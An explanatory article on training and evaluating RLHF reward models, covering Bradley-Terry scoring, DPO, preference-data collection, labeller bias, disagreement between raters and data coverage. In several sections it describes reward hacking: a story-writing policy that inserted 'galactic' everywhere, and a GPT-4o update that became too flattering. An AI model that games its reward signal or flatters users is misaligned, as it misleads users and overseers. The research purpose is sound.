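# Training and checking reward models: data coverage, learned biases and calibration

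## What a reward model is and why it is trained separately

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use this number to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, adjusting each model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a reply to someone who is upset. The language model learns whatever habits the reward model scores highly, so a flaw in the scoring can affect every conversation with the finished system. Much of the research on reward models is therefore about finding such flaws early.

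Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the modern form of the reward model to a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues with Atari games. People compared segments of play, a network learned a reward from their choices, and the game-playing program then maximised that reward. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard method for language models, which ChatGPT followed with small changes.

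### From comparisons to a trained model

Pretraining on web text produces a model that only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it to answer questions, using example answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). The model then learns from feedback in three steps.

Developers first collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one as chosen and the worse one as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these judgements are often easier to gather than expert demonstrations. For example, someone who could not write a good summary can still pick the better of two. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfit when they were spread through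 the training data, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt in one batch.

Next they fit the reward model, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small linear layer attached. This layer converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. They then train the network to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this.

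Finally they train the language model itself, which in this role is called the policy. It writes responses to a set of prompts (about 31,000 in InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model replaces human labellers at this stage because there are too many responses for them to grade. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), for example, a fairly short run of 200 training steps, with 512 responses per step, produced about 100,000 responses.

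### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers supply choices, but the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and assumes that item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the probability becomes

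P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.0 and another 1.0. Their strengths are e^2.0 = 7.39 and e^1.0 = 2.72, so the first response's share of the total is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Applying the sigmoid function to the difference in scores gives the same result, σ(1) = 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first response 73% of the time.

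Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
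| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability that it is preferred. That strength is 0.73 for a pair the model orders wrongly by one point, but only 0.02 for a pair it orders correctly by four points. Pairs that the model orders wrongly or scores closely therefore have the most influence on training.

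The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1, so the probability remains 0.73 and the loss 0.31. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention. A response that scores 3 on a cooking question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a legal question, because labellers never compared them and the loss doesn't relate scores across prompts.

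Scaling the scores, however, changes the predictions. If every score doubles, the gap in the example becomes 2 and the prediction rises from 73% to 88%. The size of a gap therefore predicts how often people would agree with the ordering, and one can test that prediction against people's choices.

The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human preferences. Because it gives each response a single score, it can't represent circular preferences, where people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Labels that record only which response was preferred also omit the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the reward model's training loss that required a wider score gap when labellers expressed a stronger preference, but it removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well. Researchers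 have proposed many variants, but none has become standard.

### How the score steers the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling is similar, but it then fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring responses, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

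The point about constants matters for rejection sampling, which can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses each, the second method takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. This method compares scores across prompts, which preference pairs don't train the reward model to do.

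Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and the standard objective has two terms:

maximise: average reward score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved since training began. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy has made 20 times likelier loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points, from its score. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

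This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. For two responses whose scores differ by one point, training to the optimum multiplies the odds between them by e^(1/β). At β = 1 that is a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the factor is just as large when the one-point gap is a scoring mistake. (Over a response of 200 tokens, 22,000 works out at only about 5% per token, so a policy can drift this far without any single word looking strange.)

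In practice, training approaches the solution in small steps, and each step needs a judgement about which responses were better than expected. That quantity is the advantage. The algorithm that InstructGPT used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, avoids the extra network by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the group's average:

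advantage of response i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 1.0, and subtracting it from each score gives advantages of +1.0, 0, −0.4 and −0.6. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, but leaves the second alone even though its score is positive. Adding the same constant to all four scores would not change the advantages.

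The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences when the scores are nearly tied. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 give advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, about as large as those the clearly separated group would get. Whether a difference of 0.02 is meaningful depends on how precise the reward model is. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out.

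These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, so multiplying every score by ten would change nothing. In KL-penalised training, the same multiplication is equivalent to dividing β by ten. A reward model can therefore be good enough to pick the best response and still give a policy the wrong training signal about how much better that response is.

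### What a separate scorer buys and what it risks

Many developers train a policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. One advantage of training a separate reward model is that it can score responses no labeller has seen, including those the policy begins to write partway through its training. The labels themselves cover only a fixed set of responses.

Training a reward model separately also lets developers test it, and discard or retrain it if it fails, before any policy learns from its mistakes. For example, they can make a response longer or more flattering and see how the score changes, using a small fraction of the compute that a policy training run needs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts by checking whether each model gave the correct response a higher score than the incorrect ones.

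A third benefit is reuse, because the same reward model can train a policy, filter a dataset and choose among samples. But Malik and colleagues found that a trained policy can turn out significantly worse if its reward model comes from a different lineage of language models, so the reward model that tops a leaderboard may be a poor choice for training a particular policy.

A large risk is that the policy is trained to raise the score, which is only an estimate of what people want. Training can push the policy toward text that the reward model scores too highly. The risk grows as training proceeds, because the policy's text becomes less like the text in the preference data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation for the reward model.

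Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories against a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward score kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with group-relative training on general instructions, using a different Bradley-Terry reward model. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw.

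### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate scorer. The derivation starts from the exact solution above. If the best policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β), then one can run the equation backwards and recover the reward from the policy:

r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

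The last term is hard to compute because it involves a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. This leaves the ordinary reward model loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Developers can minimise it on the preference pairs like any classification loss, without sampling from the policy or running a reinforcement learning loop. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every class of equivalent rewards, so in principle it loses no generality.

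Training the policy directly on preference pairs has drawbacks in practice. The pairs are fixed and do not change as the policy does, which Pan and colleagues consider the method's main weakness. The loss also rewards only a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, and training often widens it by making both less likely, with the rejected response falling further. The probability they lose may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Because the scorer exists only as a comparison between the trained policy and its starting point, it cannot be tested until the policy has been trained.

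Researchers have not fully settled how much this matters for the final model. Malik and colleagues, including Lambert, wrote in 2025 that simpler direct methods reportedly work better in many cases. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook cites several comparisons in which DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and Lambert adds that the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Many developers use DPO because it is cheap and easy to run. In hybrid methods, a reward model labels new responses from the policy, and DPO then trains the policy on them.

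### Where preference scores stand in 2026

For mathematics and code, rewards that a program can check have largely replaced learned preference scores. If a problem asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short script can extract the final answer and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs unit tests, such as checking that the tenth number is 55. Baldo and colleagues describe these verifiable rewards as the standard today and note that they sustain much longer training than preference models do. DeepSeek used no neural reward model to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because of reward hacking, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The last training stage of the full R1 model still used preference reward models for general requests, alongside verifiable rewards for reasoning problems.

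Most chatbot requests have no reference answer to check a response against. For these requests, many developers now use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defines rubrics as explicit criteria for the quality of a response, which a language model checks one by one and combines into a single reward. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, includes a hard rule that there be exactly five and a softer principle that the language stimulate curiosity. Anyone can read and edit such a list, whereas *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls preference-based reward models broadly applicable but potentially opaque.

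Rubric judges have also caught up in accuracy. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters still scored highest, at 84.1, two points ahead of the best language-model judge. In February 2026, *Open Rubric System* (2026) reported a rubric-based judge that beat the strongest open scalar reward model by an average of 5.1 points over four benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure agreement with labelled comparisons, not whether training with the judge produces a better policy, and the paper calls for larger training studies.

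Reward models trained on preferences are still useful for open-ended tasks, where quality is hard to verify and hard to specify. Baldo and colleagues argue for them using the example of clinical counselling, and cite a study in which psychiatrists showed poor agreement when rating chatbot responses with a shared rubric. A rubric also rewards only what its writers thought to include. A psychologist who could not list everything that makes a reply good may still recognise the better of two replies, and a reward model trained on many such choices can learn some of what the rubric would miss. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the leading companies still rely on these models because, as Lambert notes, the companies have not published the full details of their training.

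## Whose preferences the labels record

Most of what a reward model learns about human preferences comes from its labelled pairs. The people who assemble those pairs choose the prompts, the responses to compare and the labellers, and each choice limits what the model can learn.

### How developers build a preference dataset

Developers have labellers write prompts, or take them from logs of real conversations or public collections. They then generate candidate responses, usually with one or more language models. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses independently from 21 language models, and its pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the response engaged with the question. Community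 Alignment had one model write four candidates with deliberately diverse values, and its pairs differed in content, such as whether a response mentioned the environment. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't show whether people would have preferred a traditional one.

Companies often pay crowd workers or contractors who work for outside vendors to label the pairs. Specialised questions may need experts, who cost more. Other labels come from votes on public websites. Visitors to LMArena enter a prompt and vote on two anonymous responses, and another widely used dataset uses votes on Reddit comments. Developers can also use a language model to pick the better response. This is cheap enough to label millions of pairs, but the labels then carry that model's biases.

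### A dataset of 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and machine labelling. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompts, the responses or both. About 40% of the prompts were requests for information, 33% concerned code, 4% creative writing and less than 1% role play. More than 95% of the pairs were in English.

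The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models wrote a short guideline on what a good answer to the prompt needed. Human annotators followed these guidelines to label a small "gold" set, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Language models, given similar gold examples, labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold ones, and searched the unlabelled pool for more pairs like the gold ones, especially those the model got wrong. They searched for eight similar pairs when the model ranked a gold pair in the wrong order, but only one when it ranked the pair correctly with 90% confidence.

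The second stage used no human labelling. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, language models relabelled it. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. About 26 million pairs remained, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the small starting set, while a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open model, which was almost nine times larger. Liu and colleagues also took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them back. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels were backwards,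 at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

Another experiment tested what the human annotators contributed. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the written guidelines, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included outside tools. Most of the benefit therefore came from careful checking against a standard rather than from the annotators' unaided choices.

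The dataset is a poor record of what people in general like. Liu and colleagues employed fewer than 20 annotators, and some of the paper's authors helped. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or very roughly 100,000 in total, so each human label guided the treatment of some 260 pairs in the final set. Annotators prioritized prompts with objective, uncontroversial answers and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may miss minority preferences.

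### Labels from ordinary conversations

Chat systems have far more users than any labelling project has annotators, and users often react to a response in their next message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on these reactions, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. They dropped the messages that remained neutral, which left 186,000 responses with ratings from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

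Each rating applies to a single response, so the model can be trained without pairs of responses. It estimates the probabilities that the rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test in which the wrong response has the more polished style. The best of eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%, although the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size reached 86.5%. Peng and colleagues also built training sets of equal size from different numbers of users, and sets with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models.

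Follow-up messages can miss bad answers, because a user who gives up after one may not send another message. They also record whether the user was pleased, which can differ from whether the response was good. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update whose responses were too flattering.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

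A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button is as likely to favour one response as the other. Random errors like this mostly average out. Suppose that people are evenly split between warm responses and brisk ones. In 100 labels, the share for warm responses will typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 50%, and in 10,000 labels within about half a point. (A constant rate of wrong clicks also pulls every preference probability toward 50%. This shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves the order of the responses intact.)

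A systematic error pushes labels in the same direction, so a reward model learns it more reliably from a larger dataset. If something leads labellers to choose warm responses 53% of the time when they would otherwise be evenly split, the difference is hard to detect in 100 labels but clear in 10,000.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labellers' working conditions could cause such an error. People who spend long shifts reading about abuse or self-harm might come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels came from people in this state, and they chose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often than usual, the overall probability of choosing that response would rise from 0.50 to 0.53 (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03).

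A Bradley-Terry model would turn that shift into a score gap of log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Policy training can magnify this small gap. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, so a policy that initially gave them equal probability would choose the comforting one 77% of the time.

Developers often check label quality by measuring how much labellers agree, but people who share conditions may all lean the same way. They also provide less independent evidence. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. Together they provide only about as much statistical evidence as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it would make the shift harder for an auditor to measure.

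All of these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present strain's effect on preference labels as a hypothesis. They propose testing whether labellers' preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing material, but the test requires records that the companies hold.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of a systematic labeling error. Users in WildChat often complained when a model correctly refused a harmful request, and the complaints counted as evidence against the refusals. The researchers corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the correction, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the proper refusal above a harmful answer in 28.5% of test pairs. The correction raised this to 90.4%, but accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful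 answer should score higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

### What raters reward

Researchers used to look for such patterns by guessing a feature, such as length or politeness, and measuring its effect. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds the features automatically. It converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracts one response's list from the other's, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to represent the difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

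They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
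| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The datasets conflict on some features. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters penalise refusals. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that many were proper refusals of toxic requests that had lost to unsafe answers. Developers commonly mix several datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture is trained on these contradictory labels with no indication of which dataset each came from.

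The features are correlations, so they can mislead readers about why annotators preferred one response to another. In the case of sustainability, the examples suggest that responses raised the subject when it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the result, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

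Researchers who know which pairs carry a feature can relabel them. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the pattern against refusals, which replaced the voters' judgement on those pairs with their own. They then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy on other questions hardly changed.

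### One score for people who disagree

Labellers often disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets in which several people judged the same responses. In HelpSteer2, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of responses, labellers took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. They agreed more about harmlessness, giving identical judgements on 87% of pairs.

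A standard reward model has to turn these judgements into one score per response. Suppose a request for feedback on a poem can be answered with blunt criticism (A), gentle criticism (B) or pure praise (C). Of the raters, 55% rank the responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The 55% majority prefers A to both B and C, so A would win a majority vote.

If every pair of responses appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model instead ranks B first, with a score 0.53 points above A's. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, for an average of 72.5%. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average is 55%. C's average is 22.5%.

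| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the middle column, and more data from the same raters wouldn't help.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when comparisons depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win share. This voting rule is known as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Real preference data meets these conditions only loosely. *Open Problems in Differentiable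 Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

B may well be a reasonable choice in the example, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. But developers who train on the comparisons adopt this voting rule, intentionally or not, and its outcome depends on which responses they generated. If they had not generated the response that was pure praise, only A and B would remain, and A would win by 55% to 45%.

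Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would come first with 0.55.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the labels teach the chatbot to leave it out. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and minus one point to each of the other 80%, who find it annoying. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, yet 80% of the labels would count against it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit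 from comparisons alone, however many there are.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

Training on the share of raters who chose each response, such as 0.55, instead of only the majority's choice can preserve disagreement. A Bradley-Terry model can use these soft labels, but it gives two responses nearly equal scores when raters split evenly. It would therefore treat two bland answers that nobody can tell apart the same way as two answers that sharply divide raters.

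Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For two responses with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the predicted preference probability is

P(first preferred) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A wide spread brings the probability closer to 50% even when the means are far apart.

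The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which some labellers were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the labeller's instruction. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than hidden differences between judgements. It was 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but 53% for the two together, so the conflict between the instructions was detectable from the models' scores even though the data didn't label it.

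The spread of predicted scores also helped with safety. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. The researchers instead ranked responses by a pessimistic score, the level that a response would exceed 99% of the time. This reduced failures to 13% with a version of the model that predicts a probability for each of several score levels. Accuracy on helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

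Comparisons can't fully determine such a distribution. If two responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the formula predicts a preference of 76% for the first. Doubling all the means and standard deviations gives 76% again, so the size of the spread has no fixed meaning and can't be compared between models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra yes-or-no labels per response solve the problem. The labels record whether the response passes a low quality threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. Existing datasets rarely include these labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from other reward models or from ratings by language models, and the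 biases of those models may affect the result.

A mean and a standard deviation still describe a single hump, which fits poorly when some people love a response and others hate it. Wang and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form several clusters. The team compared these scores with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the predicted distribution was on average 0.80 points away from the human one on the 0-to-4 scale, versus 1.03 for a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

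The model recovers only part of the human disagreement. Its sampled scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. When Wang and colleagues penalised responses with widely scattered scores, the accuracy of best-of-N selection improved by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Their standard method for policy training averages the sampled scores into a single number.

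## Data coverage: what happens outside the training examples

Even a perfectly labelled dataset contains only a tiny sample of the prompts people send and the responses a language model can write. A reward model still scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. Coverage is how well the preference data represents the prompts and responses that come up while the policy trains.

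### Gaps in prompts and gaps in responses

A dataset can leave out a whole topic or language, very long conversations, or dangerous requests. The Skywork-Reward-V2 data is almost all in English and contains little role play, so it provides little direct evidence about which of two Swahili answers is better or which reply best continues a role play after fifty turns. A dataset of only harmless questions may contain no pair in which a refusal is the better response.

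A dataset can also include many prompts on a topic and still lack a particular kind of response. Suppose every medical answer in the data came from a cautious model that never cites studies. Labellers would have had no chance to reject a medical answer with an invented citation. If the policy starts inventing citations halfway through training, the reward model has to score those answers without having trained on any such labelled examples.

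Developers can look for missing prompts before training starts by comparing the prompts in the preference data with those they plan to use for the policy. Missing responses are harder to foresee because the policy's responses change as it trains.

### How the network fills the gaps

Comparisons constrain the relative scores of two responses only if they link them, either directly or through other responses. Suppose labellers judge four responses to one prompt in two pairs, A against B and C against D. Their labels constrain the score gap within each pair, but adding 5 points to the scores of both C and D would leave the loss unchanged, so the labels don't determine whether C is better than A. A comparison between B and C would link the pairs. If a fifth response, E, appears in no comparison, any score for E fits the labels equally well.

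A neural network still gives E a score, because the parameters that training adjusts to fit the other four responses also determine the output for E. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, illustrate this with three responses that have two numerical features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose a linear model scores each response as a weighted sum of its features. If the labels put the second response one point above the first, the model must put the third one point above the second, although no labeller has seen the third. Song and colleagues use the example to explain how preference training can correctly favour a good response that is missing from the data.

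A reward model that extrapolates a pattern from its training data will give the wrong scores where that pattern no longer holds. Suppose labellers compared explanations containing one, two or three worked examples and usually preferred the ones with more. A reward model that learned to add a point per example would score an explanation with thirty examples far above one with three, though few people would want to read it.

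Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well reward models generalise from one preference dataset to another. They trained each reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on the others in the same category. They mainly wanted to know whether a small model's labels can train a larger model. On new pairs from the training dataset, larger models trained on those labels were on average only 1.0 point less accurate than models trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, the shortfall was 6.4 points. About 1.2 points of this came from the small model's labels, and the other 5.2 remained even with the original labels.

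A test on held-out pairs from the training dataset would therefore have missed most of the problem. It's unclear from the experiment which gap in the data was responsible, because the datasets differed in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules. Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall on other datasets to 5.5 points by penalising large changes to the network's internal representations during training. This suggests that what the network learned before preference training helps it score unfamiliar text.

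### How much an error can grow

The coverage coefficient measures the mismatch between the data and the policy. In the version that Song and colleagues use, it is the largest ratio, over all prompts x and responses y, between the policy's probability of the response and the data's:

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where π is the policy and μ is the source of the responses in the preference data. A response that the policy writes and the data source never produces makes the coefficient infinite.

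This ratio limits how much the reward model's average error can grow when it moves from the data to the policy's responses. For a single prompt, the average error under the policy is

Σ π(y) × error(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × error(y) ≤ C × Σ μ(y) × error(y).

The first step multiplies and divides each term by μ(y). The second replaces every ratio with the largest one, C, which leaves C times the average error on the data.

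Suppose one type of response, such as an answer with invented citations, makes up 1% of the data and 60% of the policy's output. The mix of responses within each type is the same in both. The reward model scores this type one point too high and everything else correctly.

| Type of response | Share of the data | Share of the policy's output | Ratio | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 1% | 60% | 60 | 1 |
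| Everything else | 99% | 40% | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Average error** | **0.01** | **0.6** | | |

The average error rises from 0.01 to 0.6, the most that a coefficient of 60 allows. An ordinary accuracy test would barely show the problem, because only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain a response with invented citations. Even if the reward model ordered all of those pairs wrongly, its accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points.

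The coefficient gives the worst case. If the reward model were wrong by 0.01 on every response, its average error on the policy's responses would also be 0.01, whatever the policy wrote. But policy training tends to come close to the worst case, because it shifts probability toward responses with high scores, including those with scores that are too high.

Gaps in prompt coverage and response coverage multiply. If medical questions are 5 times as common in policy training as in the preference data, and the policy answers them with invented citations 12 times as often as the data source did, the combined ratio is again 60. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a similar result with a coefficient that is less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. To calculate it, they square the ratios, average them over the data and take the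 square root, which gives 6.0 in the citation example. Their bound is this coefficient times the square root of the average squared error, here 0.1, which also gives 0.6. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) averages the ratio over the policy's responses, which gives 36.

The KL penalty gives only limited protection, even when the starting model wrote the responses in the preference data. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it permits large increases in rare responses. Raising the rate of invented citations from 1% to 60% produces a KL divergence of 2.1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.21 points, but the scoring error raises the policy's average score by 0.59 points, so the change still increases the policy's total reward. Song and colleagues show that the largest ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so limiting the divergence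 alone guarantees little about the reward model's accuracy.

### Why more of the same data may not help

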